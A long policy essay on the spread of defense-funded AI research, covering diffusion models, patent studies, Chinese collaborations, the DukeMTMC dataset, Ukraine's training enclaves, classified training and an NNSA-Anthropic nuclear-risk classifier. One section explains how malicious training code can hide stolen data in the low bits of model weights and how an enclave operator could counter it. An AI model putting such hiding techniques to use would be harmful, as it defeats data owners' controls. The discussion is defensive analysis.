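### From a Navy award to image generators

Many image generators use an AI method described in an openly published paper, *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), by Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel of the University of California, Berkeley. The method produces pictures by removing noise. "Diffusion" in the title refers to the gradual spread of noise through an image.

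During training, the program takes a real image and mixes it with random noise. It can do this at any of 1,000 levels, from almost no noise to almost nothing else:

x_t = √(ā_t) · x_0 + √(1 − ā_t) · ε

Here x_0 is the original image, ε is the random noise, and x_t is the mixture at level t. As t rises, ā_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so the mixture contains less of the image and more noise. A neural network predicts the noise from the mixture and the level, and training reduces the squared difference between the predicted noise and the true noise.

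To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise. At each of 1,000 steps, the network estimates the noise in the picture, and the program removes a little of it. The program then adds a smaller amount of fresh noise, except at the last step. Other researchers had proposed this general approach in 2015. The Berkeley team simplified the training and showed that the images could compete with those from the best methods of the time.

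The paper's funding note lists "ONR PECASE", a National Science Foundation fellowship and Google, which provided computing time on its specialized chips. ONR is the Office of Naval Research, and PECASE is the Presidential Early Career Award for Scientists and Engineers. The note shows that Navy money supported the team, but not how much of the work the Navy paid for or whether anyone in the Navy had asked for an image generator.

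The team posted the paper online in June 2020 and released its code. Nichol and Dhariwal (2021) at OpenAI found in *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* that the images got steadily better as the models grew and received more computing power. For a company, this finding was probably as valuable as the method itself, because it meant that spending more money would produce a better product. Nichol and Dhariwal also published their code and their trained models.

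OpenAI then built the method into DALL-E 2, an image generator it announced in April 2022. That August, Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion, which grew out of work at a German university and the company Runway. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models in Six Simple Steps* (Turner, Diaconu and colleagues, 2024) notes that diffusion models have since spread to video, protein design and weather forecasting. Ho and Jain also took their know-how into industry. Ho worked on the image generator Imagen at Google and later co-founded the image company Ideogram, while Jain co-founded Genmo, which makes video models.

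The Navy had no say in any of these steps. It could not know who had read the paper, and nobody needed a license to use the idea. Even if Berkeley had patented the method, the Navy's usual rights under the Bayh-Dole Act would not have let it decide who could use it. OpenAI kept control of DALL-E 2 by running it on its own servers, but Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion and could no longer control how they were used.

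Image generators would probably exist even without the Navy's funding. Yang Song and Stefano Ermon of Stanford had published a closely related method in 2019, and companies would probably have arrived at something similar. Classifying the Berkeley project would have achieved little, because the team could have returned to its other funders and other groups were close behind.

### What the patent record can measure

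In *Evaluating Defense Basic Research Portfolios Through Patent-Paper Linkages*, written for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, Whitehair and Johnson (2026) tried to measure how much defense-funded research ends up in companies. They collected papers from 2010 to 2015 that acknowledged funding from any of four defense research agencies, then searched for US patents that cited those papers. They covered all fields of science, not only AI.

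The search combined three public databases. OpenAlex records which funders a paper acknowledges, Reliance on Science lists the scientific papers that patents cite, and PatentsView identifies the patents' owners. Whitehair and Johnson then checked the owners against a government list of companies that held defense contracts in the same years.

| Agency that funded the papers | Patents citing them | Patents owned by defense contractors | Contractors' share | Number of contractors |
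|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force Office of Scientific Research | 4,463 | 1,130 | 25.3% | 130 |
| Army Research Office | 3,376 | 929 | 27.5% | 98 |
| DARPA | 6,847 | 1,851 | 27.0% | 128 |
| Office of Naval Research | 4,731 | 1,217 | 25.7% | 124 |
| All four added together | 19,417 | 5,127 | 26.4% | – |

The Air Force share is calculated from the counts; Whitehair and Johnson print 25.0 percent. The last row is a sum that counts a patent more than once if it cites papers from more than one agency, so the true number of patents is lower than 19,417. The study is also inconsistent about whether the figures are citations or distinct patents.

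About three-quarters of the patents belonged to owners outside the defense industrial base, which fits the view that military research flows into civilian companies. But the study defines a contractor broadly, as any company that had a contract directly with the Defense Department, whether it sold missiles or office software. IBM, Intel and Google were among the most prominent users of the research, and one such contract would be enough to count all of a company's patents as defense-owned. The definition also excludes subcontractors, which may do only military work.

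Whitehair and Johnson point out that the contractors' share hardly varies between agencies, and they take this as a sign that defense research in general produces a stable proportion of militarily relevant knowledge. Testing that conclusion requires a comparison group. If defense contractors also owned a quarter of the patents citing papers funded by the National Science Foundation, the figure would reflect who files patents more than what the military funds.

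Patents cited DARPA's papers the most, both in total and per paper. However, the DARPA and Navy figures include applied research and technology development, while the Army and Air Force figures cover only basic research. DARPA may therefore lead only because it paid for work closer to a product. Its research also seems to have spread most widely beyond defense contractors, which made up 14.8 percent of the organizations whose patents cited DARPA's papers, compared with 18.7 percent for the Air Force office.

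A patent citation is weak evidence that anyone used the research. Inventors sometimes cite a paper because they built on it, but they also cite papers to show how their invention differs, and lawyers and patent examiners add their own references. The database includes citations in the main text of a patent, which tend to reflect inventors' knowledge better than the list on the front page. It still leaves out companies that use a published method without patenting anything, as AI developers often do, so patent counts could easily understate how much AI research companies use.

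Whitehair and Johnson suggest that agencies build tools to alert program managers when a new patent cites research they funded. Such a tool would restore a little of an agency's ability to know who holds a capability. But the alert would arrive after the company had applied for its patent, and the agency could do nothing to stop it.

In *The Direction of Technical Change in AI and the Trajectory Effects of Government Funding* (2021), Iori, Martinelli and Mina treated US AI patents as a network in which inventions build on earlier ones, and measured how strongly each patent influenced the chains of invention that followed. Patents from government grants had a large influence, and those filed by government agencies had an even larger one. The effect was strongest in the early phases of AI and weakened as private investment took over. This agrees with the history of the field, but the study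 covers civilian as well as military funders, and owners sometimes fail to report government support in their patents.

### How public research money affects private research

Patent studies trace how ideas spread. Economists have also asked whether public money changes how much companies spend on their own research. It could replace private spending, if the government pays for work a company had already planned, or it could encourage more.

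*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2025) uses data on industries in OECD countries, most of which are rich, and on individual French firms. Simply comparing industries that receive more government money with those that receive less would be misleading, because governments may fund industries that are already growing. The economists therefore relied on changes in defense research budgets, which often follow wars and political decisions that have little to do with an industry's commercial prospects.

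"The Intellectual Spoils of War?" estimates that a 10 percent increase in government-funded research leads to a 5 to 6 percent increase in privately funded research. The effect in dollars depends on how much companies already spend. In an industry where the government spends $1 billion a year on research and companies spend $4 billion, an extra $100 million of public money would lead companies to spend another $200 million to $240 million.

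The study also found that public research spending in one country raised private research spending in the same industry in other countries. Foreign companies may be learning from the research or spending more to keep up with American competitors. Either way, some of the commercial response to a defense program occurs outside the jurisdiction of the government that paid for it. These findings are averages across many industries and years, so they cannot show what effect an additional public dollar for AI would have now that private investment is so large.

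### Papers written with Chinese institutions

Washington seldom worries about spillovers to an ally's companies, but China's military reads American papers too. *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025), a report by Republicans on the House Select Committee on the CCP, identified about 1,400 papers from June 2023 to June 2025 that acknowledged Defense Department support and had Chinese collaborators. Just over half involved institutions tied to China's defense research and industry.

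The amount of money involved is less clear. *Pentagon-funded research at colleges has aided the Chinese military* (2025), an Associated Press story in The Independent, reported that some 700 defense grants worth more than $2.5 billion had funded the papers. The committee's own summary refers to "over 300 DOD grants". The $2.5 billion appears to be the total value of the grants, not the amount spent on the joint papers or sent to China. Under this approach, if a $5 million grant supported 20 papers and one had a Chinese co-author, the total would include the full $5 million.

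One of the committee's examples is a 2025 paper on Markov decision processes, a mathematical framework for making a series of choices with uncertain outcomes. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin and Arizona State University wrote it with colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Beihang University. Beihang works closely with the Chinese military and has been on a US trade blacklist since 2001. The Navy funded the paper through a grant for "Attack-Resilient Mission Planning for Swarms of Autonomous Systems".

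The shared byline is good evidence that the researchers worked together and that a defense grant supported at least one of them. It doesn't prove that Beihang received American money or learned anything that wasn't in the published paper, and it doesn't show which way knowledge flowed. In another of the committee's cases, researchers from MIT and Peking University used Chinese supercomputers for a project with US Army funding, so the American side was also getting something from China.

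The grant's title is better evidence of what the Navy hoped to gain from the research than of what Beihang actually gained. Markov decision processes are standard tools in civilian robotics and logistics. The Select Committee on the CCP argues that such collaborations also give China early notice of what the US military wants to develop. That is plausible, but the titles of unclassified grants are often public anyway.

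The committee has stronger evidence where it traced individual researchers. A defense-funded professor at Duke University ran a joint aerodynamics laboratory with Northwestern Polytechnical University, another Chinese university with close military ties. Two researchers who had studied with the professor at Duke held posts at the Chinese university, and the committee found a series of defense projects in their records. One had been affiliated with a Chinese defense laboratory before coming to Duke. Researchers who work together for years can pass on know-how that their joint papers leave out.

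An older Duke case involved a laboratory with Air Force funding, which in 2006 built a prototype "invisibility cloak" that deflected microwaves. According to the committee, a doctoral student allegedly passed the laboratory's unpublished work to China, and a Chinese group then published some of it before Duke could. NSDD-189 frees researchers to publish their own work, but it does not authorize anyone to take a colleague's.

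These cases are a stronger reason for concern about close partnerships than the count of 1,400 papers alone. But neither of the Duke cases involves AI, a field in which the published paper and code may already contain much of what a competitor needs.

### DukeMTMC

A third Duke project shows what can happen without a partnership. For 85 minutes in March 2014, computer scientists at the university used eight cameras to film people walking around campus. The resulting dataset, DukeMTMC, followed more than 2,700 people from one camera to the next. It was meant to help researchers build and compare programs for tracking many people across many cameras. The Army Research Office and the National Science Foundation helped pay for the work, and the team put the data online in 2016.

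Researchers around the world downloaded it. In 2019 Adam Harvey, an artist and researcher who investigates the images behind surveillance technology, traced its use through published papers and found Chinese surveillance companies among the users. Researchers from SenseTime and SenseNets, for example, had used it to test a program that recognizes the same person in footage from different cameras. Both companies have been linked to the surveillance of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China.

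Duke took the dataset down that year. A university spokesperson said the researchers had broken the terms of their ethics approval by filming outdoors and making the data available without protections. Carlo Tomasi, the professor in charge, apologized to students. But other groups had made copies and built new datasets from them, and researchers kept using these after Duke withdrew the original.

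The students lost their privacy, and the United States gave a foreign surveillance industry a free way to test its products. Neither harm required a Chinese co-author, and even a complete ban on joint research would not have prevented them, because anyone could still have used the download page.

The team could have kept most of the benefit and more control by releasing the data only to approved applicants, or by keeping the footage in a data enclave and testing other people's programs there. Army officials would not have needed to classify anything, but someone would have had to think about misuse before the footage went online.

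The committee's report raises the same ethical problem in a more recent case. In 2024, Navy-funded researchers at Rutgers University and co-authors from Alibaba's research academy published a paper on distributed learning. The academy also works on face recognition and on matching people across cameras, the task DukeMTMC was built for, although the paper itself was not about surveillance.

### The January 2026 reviews

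In January 2026 the Defense Department tightened its checks on the researchers it funds. It barred research awards to companies on its list of Chinese military companies, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*. It also planned a shared database of risk reviews, more spot checks of existing awards and, where practicable, automated monitoring. The Select Committee on the CCP had complained that offices within the department did not share their assessments, even of the same person, and did not check on grants after awarding them. The department also promised to assess the damage in selected cases from the committee's reports, according to the committee's *ICYMI* (2026).

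Officials apply the policy with a decision matrix, which the Department of War (2026) updated to match. They review the main researchers on a proposal on four subjects: foreign talent recruitment programs, foreign funding, patents, and ties to organizations on 13 government lists. Depending on what they find, they must refuse funding, require steps to reduce the risk, or let the project proceed.

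Suppose a professor asks the Army for money to improve vehicle recognition in haze. If the proposal names a laboratory at Beihang as a partner, the Army has to refuse, because Beihang is on one of the lists. If the professor wrote a paper with someone at Beihang three years ago but plans no further work with them, then under the matrix the Army must require some protective measure but may not reject the proposal on that ground alone. The evidence supports treating co-authorship as a reason to look more closely, but not much more.

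Patents get similar treatment. If the professor had filed for a patent in China on US-funded work before filing in the United States, the Army would have to require protective measures but could still award the grant. The committee had criticized the department for only discouraging this practice.

The reviews apply only to "covered individuals", whom the university designates as essential to the project, and this often leaves out doctoral students. That is a large gap, which the committee had also criticized. Closing it would be expensive, since universities would have to vet thousands of students, and it might drive away people whom American laboratories need. But the student in the invisibility cloak case could have avoided review for the same reason.

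The matrix may also conflict with NSDD-189, which forbids restrictions on the "conduct or reporting" of unclassified fundamental research unless a statute provides for them. A ban on certain partners restricts how researchers conduct their work. For one of the 13 lists, the ban comes from a law for fiscal 2026. The department extended it to the other lists through its own memorandum, so universities could argue that the extension goes further than the directive allows. The department could answer that it is only choosing what to pay for, and that researchers remain free to work with anyone at their own expense.

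The new rules don't limit what the professor may publish. When the haze paper comes out, the laboratory at Beihang can download it the same day as everyone else. The reviews can slow the transfer of know-how and unpublished results, which pass between people, but not the spread of the published idea.

### The audits and the universities' reply

The department went further in August 2026, when it ordered 30 universities to review their foreign partnerships, Hollingsworth (2026) reported in *Pentagon pushes 'zero tolerance' audit on foreign university partnerships*. The universities had two weeks to end any partnership the department considered a problem or risk losing funding. An official said the 30 included Harvard, MIT and Johns Hopkins. The review was based on a list of 130 foreign institutions, mostly Chinese, which the department had updated in July.

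In October the department announced that all 30 universities had dealt with the relationships it had identified. *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026) reports more than 80 "termination-related actions", some involving institutions not on the list. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2026) describes these as more than 80 terminated collaborations with Chinese entities of concern. The two descriptions may not mean the same thing, and neither shows how many of the partnerships involved sensitive research. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, wants Congress to apply a similar ban to research money from every federal agency.

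Higher education groups opposed the audit, according to The College Fix's *Universities end 80 foreign agreements after national security audit* (2026). Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents college presidents, told the Associated Press that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence. She said the council had helped the government create the first version of the list during President Trump's first term, and that most of its members had since moved away from research partnerships with the institutions on it.

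Spreitzer also worried that universities would be blamed for partnerships that predated the list. The decision matrix partly supports this concern. Officials look at the last five years of a researcher's papers, but they check the co-authors' institutions against the lists in force on the day of the review. A researcher can therefore need protective measures because of a paper written with a laboratory that was not on any list at the time.

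The Chinese embassy objected that the United States was politicizing normal academic exchange. The Defense Department's matrix describes international collaboration as important for progress in fundamental research. The House investigators said they did not want to end all joint work with China, only work with institutions connected to its military. The disagreement is mostly about how many institutions count as connected. China encourages civilian universities to support its armed forces, so a broad definition could cover much of its best engineering and AI research.

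### Objections to military funding itself

Other critics object to the American military's role in research, whoever the foreign partners are. Protests against the Vietnam War led Stanford to cut ties in 1970 with the Stanford Research Institute, which became SRI, where Siri later originated. In the Mansfield Amendment of 1969, Congress told the Defense Department to fund only research with a direct relationship to a military function. Senator Mike Mansfield thought civilian agencies should pay for the rest.

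The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers has long refused military money, and explained why in an essay, *Why Don't I Take Military Funding?* In the late 1970s he finished a doctoral thesis on how people form mental maps of their surroundings. The only agency interested in supporting the work, he wrote, wanted cruise missiles that could find their own way to a target. He switched to medical AI and later returned to robots with civilian funding.

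Open publication weakens one reason for refusing defense funding. If Kuipers had continued the same research with a civilian grant and published it, missile designers could still have read it. A researcher who wants to keep an idea out of weapons would have to leave it unpublished or, as Kuipers did, choose another subject.

But funders also influence what people study. The Army had a use for programs that track people across cameras, and its money helped produce a dataset for building them. The Navy's award to the Berkeley team seems to have left much more freedom, since the team spent it on a method for generating images. Critics of military funding have a stronger case when an agency chooses the problem than when it funds a promising scientist and lets them choose.

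## Government data used to train company models

The Duke team lost control of its footage because anyone could download it. A government can keep its footage and still give away much of its value by letting a company train a model on it. During training, a program compares the model's predictions with the correct labels and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. The finished model can find a truck under trees in pictures it has never processed, and it no longer needs the training pictures. The company may leave with a better version of its own product without taking any government code or files.

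The usual contract rules can fail to cover a company's use of government data to train its models, because those rules depend on who paid for the software. A company that pays for its own engineers and computing could claim that it developed the model at private expense, even if the Army spent years collecting the footage. The government therefore needs a separate contract term about training. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to bar vendors from training commercial AI on nonpublic government data without explicit consent, but its guidance does not cover national security systems.

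### Police contracts in China

The best evidence that government data helps companies build commercial products comes from Chinese police contracts. A face-recognition firm that works for a local police agency may get access to the agency's street-camera video, which no private company could collect on the same scale. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied whether this access led Chinese firms to develop more software for commercial customers.

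The researchers could not see how much video each firm received, so they estimated it from the contracting agency's capacity to collect surveillance video. They called a contract "data-rich" if that capacity was high and "data-scarce" if it was low. They measured output by counting the software products that firms registered with the Chinese government, separating commercial products from those meant for government customers.

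The economists used a method called triple differences, which mainly compares how much firms' output changed after a data-rich contract with how much it changed after a data-scarce one. If firms released two extra commercial products after a data-scarce contract and four after a data-rich one, the data would explain about two of the four, because both kinds of contract bring money, experience and official connections. Comparing firms that had police contracts with firms that had none would have been misleading, because better firms probably win more contracts.

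Firms with data-rich contracts later developed substantially more commercial software than firms with data-scarce ones. They also developed more software for storing and handling large amounts of data, which suggests they were working with the police video.

The police did not hand out contracts at random, however. Agencies with many cameras may also be more demanding customers, and a firm can learn a lot from a demanding customer. The economists tested several such explanations, but no such study can exclude them all. A count of registered products is also a poor measure of their quality or sales. Face recognition is an unusually favorable case, because police and office building managers want almost the same product. A model that finds tanks is less like what a port operator needs, so military data may help commercial products less.

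The economists argue that firms benefited partly because they could reuse both the data and the trained algorithms. A data enclave would stop firms from reusing the data but not the algorithms. The study does not separate the effects of these two kinds of reuse, so it does not show how much of the benefit would have remained if the police had kept their video in an enclave.

### Ukraine's data enclaves

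Ukraine has two platforms meant to let companies train models on recordings from its war without handing the recordings over. One of them, the Brave1 Dataroom, opened in January 2026 and holds images of aerial targets from ordinary and thermal cameras. More than 100 Ukrainian companies have access, many of them to develop drones that intercept Russia's Shahed attack drones, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. Palantir, the American data company that In-Q-Tel backed early on, helped build the Dataroom.

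The second platform, Avengers Labs, holds 5 million labeled frames of a wider range of targets, including tanks, artillery, air defenses, infantry and drones. Most of the frames come from DELTA, the system Ukraine's forces use to follow the battle and plan operations. Companies can use the labels to select the frames they need. Ruslan Prylypko, who works on command systems at the volunteer group Aerorozvidka, told CEPA, a think tank, that a developer of Shahed interceptors wants thousands of pictures of Shaheds from different angles and doesn't need pictures of trenches.

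Ukraine's Ministry of Defence has already trained its own detector on this data. According to the ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, it detects 70 percent of all enemy targets in real time, across more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. The ministry gives no false alarm rate, so the figure is hard to judge, because a detector can find more tanks if it also mistakes more tractors for tanks.

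On March 12, 2026, Ukraine's government opened its battlefield data to allies for training AI models. Foreign governments and companies had been asking for the data, Reuters reported in *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026). The prime minister called the scheme an experimental project, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Cabinet launches project providing access to battlefield data* (2026).

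A company must pass a background check before it can use Avengers Labs. Its owners and managers must not have ties to Russia, and the company must not own businesses there, operate in occupied territory or be under sanctions. Ukrainian companies then sign a license with the ministry.

Developers train models without handling the footage. They write code to train and test a model and submit it to the platform, which runs it on the data. Yurii Myronenko, the ministry's inspector general, said developers "cannot copy or extract the data itself". UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI* adds that the platform follows security guidelines from NIST, the US standards institute, and that major firms audit the platform every year. The ministry also anonymizes the data and delays its release to protect soldiers who are still fighting.

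Britain was the first foreign government to get access to the platform, although Ukraine had shared some training data with allies before. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy and Prime Minister Andy Burnham signed a declaration in Kyiv on August 24. In return, Britain offered help from its universities, researchers and technology companies. Britain had also agreed to let the missile maker MBDA release classified information about British parts of the SCALP missile, so that Ukraine could assemble SCALPs itself. DroneXL (2026) describes this as part of what Britain gave in exchange for access, while the British announcement mentions it alongside the deal without describing it as part of an exchange.

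In September, the British defense ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for Ukraine's AI training platform for drone technology (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*). In November, Denmark signed a letter of intent that includes access to Avengers Labs (Singsit, 2026, *Ukraine, Denmark agree on defence AI cooperation, Avengers Labs access*).

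### What leaves the enclave

Suppose a British company trains a vehicle detector at Avengers Labs for use on its drones. The footage stays with the Ukrainian ministry, but each drone has to carry a copy of the trained model. Britain particularly wants systems that keep working when communications fail, so the drones cannot rely on a server in Kyiv to process their pictures. Russia could recover a copy of the model from a drone that crashed behind its lines, and the company could install the same model in a product for another customer.

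The enclave gives Ukraine strong control over training but none over the finished model. The ministry knows which companies have used the data, and it can refuse an applicant or shut out a partner. Any limit on selling the model has to come from a license or from law. Government Resolution No. 310 of March 2026 sets the terms for taking part. The conditions in the ministry's announcement concern the company's own ties to Russia, not its customers.

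The UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent* adds little protection. It refers to "trusted safeguards on data, IP and export controls" but leaves the details to later arrangements. The two governments will share the results with trusted allies "by mutual agreement", which looks like a veto over further transfer, but the declaration is not legally binding. It also does not mention what a company may do with a model it has trained.

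Since July 2, Ukraine has also had a procedure for licensing intellectual property that belongs to its military authorities. Foreign companies can apply, a license may let them sublicense the technology, and the state can end the license if they do not use it (Baker McKenzie, 2026). Ukraine's controls on transfers of military and dual-use goods may also apply. The ministry could use this procedure to decide who else received the British company's model, but only if it owned the model.

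Ukraine cannot recall a model trained on its data, but it still has some leverage over its partners because the war keeps changing. Russian crews fit tanks with cages, improvised armor and camouflage, and a detector trained on older pictures may no longer recognize them. Steckler and Winter-Levy argue in *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (2026) that partners who end the partnership lose the new data they need to keep their models current.

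Steckler and Winter-Levy concede that this advantage has limits. Battlefield data loses value as wars change, the United States and Israel have combat data of their own, and artificially generated data is improving. If Ukraine restricts access too tightly, its partners may invest in these alternatives. Ukraine also has less control over civilian products, because a model that counts trucks at a port can work without recent images of military camouflage.

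The British government has started pilot projects with three startups, Sintela, Mind Foundry and Skyral. One project uses buried fiber-optic cables and AI to detect people approaching a military base, including "protestors and hostile actors". The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* suggests that airports, prisons, railways and energy plants could use the system later. The project draws on Ukrainian data, but the government has not specified which data, and some kinds, such as pictures of tanks, would not obviously help to interpret signals from a cable. Still, one of the first foreign uses of data that Ukraine gathered to fight an invading army may be to watch for protesters in Britain.

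Military uses may change too. A defense source told Rozouvan (2026, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*) that Britain is considering using the data for "decision support and target identification". Myronenko said that in Ukraine's system the AI recommends an attack and a human operator decides. But the ministry also describes drones that enter an area, find a target on their own and act "in accordance with the mission logic". A foreign buyer could give operators an even smaller role unless the license prohibited it and someone checked for compliance.

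### Secrets inside the weights

The footage itself could also leave inside a model. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (2017), by Congzheng Song, Thomas Ristenpart and Vitaly Shmatikov, examines a very similar arrangement, in which an outsider writes the training code, never sees the data and later receives the trained model. The paper shows that malicious code can hide training data in a model that is about as accurate as one trained with ordinary code.

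The simplest of their methods hides data in the last digits of each weight, which hardly affect the model's answers. Suppose a detector has 50 million 32-bit weights, and the code overwrites the last 16 bits of each with data from stolen images. The model could carry 100 megabytes of footage, or about 1,000 frames compressed to 100 kilobytes each. That is a tiny share of the 5 million frames in Avengers Labs, but a thief could choose the most revealing ones.

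An enclave's operator can block this method by rounding the weights before release. Other methods spread the hidden data more subtly, and rules against copying files would not catch them. They can also look like ordinary training techniques, so the operator has to inspect the submitted code as well.

A model trained by an honest company can leak data too. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and colleagues recovered hundreds of exact passages from the training data of OpenAI's GPT-2 just by querying it. Some contained names, phone numbers and email addresses. A vehicle detector is harder to exploit this way because it produces boxes and labels, not text or pictures.

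Differential privacy, a technique that adds noise during training, puts a mathematical limit on such leaks. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one frame, and M the training procedure. In its simplest form, the guarantee is that for every set S of possible trained models:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The operator chooses ε, and a smaller value gives more privacy but usually a less accurate model. If ε is 0.1, including a particular frame makes any result at most about 1.11 times as likely, so the finished weights reveal very little about that frame.

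Differential privacy protects drone video less well because one flight produces many nearly identical frames. The limit on how much the training data can change the probability of any result rises from a factor of e^0.1 for one frame to e^10, or about 22,000, for 100 frames together, which is practically no protection. To protect a whole flight, the operator would have to treat it as a single item and add much more noise. Differential privacy also does not hide patterns that appear across many flights, because the model is trained to learn them. If a detector recognizes one rare air-defense vehicle unusually well, an adversary could infer that Ukraine has a lot of footage of it.

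### Training on classified data in the United States

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the US Defense Department was discussing a similar arrangement for classified data. AI companies would train military versions of their models on material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments, in data centers accredited for classified work. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the department would still own the data, and company employees would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. Officials planned to test the models first on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images.

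Some commercial models already worked with classified documents, but they only read them to answer questions, which left the models' weights unchanged. The department can check a user's clearance before supplying a report to the model, and can remove the report later. If the model trains on the report, what it learns is spread across its weights, and the department has no separate file to lock or delete.

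Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned that people could learn things they were not cleared to know if the whole Defense Department used the same model, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. For example, an analyst with a low-level clearance might ask about a foreign port and get an answer based on information from a secret informant there. The department could train a separate model for each level of access, but each would cost money, and the models for less sensitive work would learn from less data.

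Neither account of the plan identifies who would own the trained models. Ownership is hard to settle for any commercial model that a company fine-tunes at public expense. It would matter less here than in Ukraine, though. Weights that contain classified information would presumably also be classified, so a company could not put them in a commercial product even if it owned them.

The American plan is more restrictive than Ukraine's enclave because it keeps the model inside along with the data. It suits an assistant for analysts, who can work at a secure site, better than software for a drone that might be captured. The unclassified tests are more likely to help a company's other products, since classification would not cover lessons about training on satellite images, which would be useful to a mapping firm.

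Engadget expected the department to work with OpenAI and xAI, which had recently signed agreements with it. Anthropic seemed less likely to take part because of its dispute with the government over surveillance and autonomous weapons.

### The Genesis Mission

The Department of Energy also has data that AI companies want. Its 17 national laboratories run some of the world's fastest supercomputers, and their experiments produce large scientific datasets. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an executive order that directed the department to connect these computers and datasets in one platform, train scientific AI models on it and build AI agents that could test hypotheses and automate research. The following month the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI.

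The order required the department to set clear policies on ownership, licensing, trade secrets and commercialization for work done under the mission. Outside partners would also have to follow common rules on access to data and models, including classification and export-control requirements. These terms matter because the order covers trained models as well as data. If a company could keep a model trained on a laboratory's unpublished measurements, it would benefit from the laboratory's many failed experiments.

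The arrangements the order names include cooperative research and development agreements. Federal law generally allows a laboratory to keep commercially valuable results from such an agreement confidential for up to five years. The usual patent terms do not cover model weights, so an agreement has to settle separately whether the company may keep the weights and sell products that use them.

The order also asked for policies on innovations from AI-directed experiments. Those could be unpatentable, because a federal appeals court held in 2022 that only a human can be an inventor under US law. If an AI system proposes a new battery material and a robot makes it, with no person contributing enough to count as the inventor, nobody can patent it. The government would then have neither its usual free license nor march-in rights, and the company could keep the recipe secret.

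### A nuclear safeguard

The government can also use its knowledge to make a company's product less dangerous. AI companies want their models to refuse to help anyone build a nuclear weapon, but most of the information they need to recognize dangerous questions is classified. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the US nuclear arsenal, has that information and began testing Anthropic's Claude models for nuclear risks in 2024.

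The NNSA and Anthropic then built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear topics into harmless and concerning ones. It should pass a student's question about how a reactor works, for example, but flag a request for help designing a weapon. Because the NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations, the agency supplied a list of warning signs that it could release. Anthropic used the list to write the classifier and several hundred artificial test prompts.

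Anthropic reported in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* (2025) that the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the prompts about nuclear weapons in a test with artificial prompts and raised no false alarms. It missed about one dangerous prompt in twenty. The artificial prompts also may not have imitated well how a person rephrases a question and tries again after being refused.

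The classifier raised no false alarms in the test, but the test was small. A classifier that makes no errors on 100 harmless prompts could still have a true error rate as high as 3 percent, which would mean 30,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations about nuclear topics. When Anthropic tried the classifier on real conversations, it flagged some harmless discussions of news events in the Middle East. Anthropic reduced the problem by having an AI system review groups of flagged conversations together.

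The classifier lets the NNSA influence how people use a model it neither paid for nor owns. But Anthropic runs the classifier on its own servers and could change it or switch it off. The classifier would not work on a model whose weights are public, because users could run the model without it. Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, so that other companies could build similar safeguards. Those companies would still need the NNSA, or someone with the same knowledge, to tell them which warning signs matter.

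## Classification and invention secrecy

The NNSA could give Anthropic only a list of warning signs because the knowledge behind the list is classified. Classification is the government's main way to stop diffusion before it starts. The government can also impose a secrecy order on a patent application, even if the inventor has never taken government money.

### What the government can classify

Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, sets the rules for classified information. Only the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials they designate can classify something for the first time, and they must judge that its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security. They can classify only information that is "owned by, produced by or for, or is under the control of" the US government and that belongs to one of several listed categories, which include scientific and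 technological matters.

If the Army pays a company to train the drone model, the company produces the model for the government, so the Army can classify the weights even if the company owns them. In principle, the Army then has all four powers of control: it knows who has clearance to use the model, sets the conditions, can have anyone who passes it on prosecuted, and can demand the copies back. The company also loses its civilian market, because it cannot sell a classified model to a port that wants to count trucks.

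The Army cannot classify a model that a company trains with its own money and data, even if it is identical to one the Army paid for. This rules out classifying most advanced AI, because private companies pay for nearly all the leading models. A company can agree to build a classified version for the government, but its commercial version stays unclassified.

Nuclear weapons are the exception. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress revised in 1954, restricts "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, whoever produces it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed a bomb on paper from public sources, and the government classified the result. Three years later the government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its writer had assembled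 from unclassified material. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the courts have never settled whether the doctrine is constitutional.

Congress has passed no such law for AI. It could try to copy one feature of the nuclear rules, which let researchers work openly on some new ways of separating isotopes until a method shows a "reasonable potential" to produce useful amounts of bomb material. An AI law could apply only above some level of capability. But a bomb builder also needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which governments can guard. Few civilians have any use for a bomb design, whereas a secrecy rule for advanced AI would cover products that millions of people already use.

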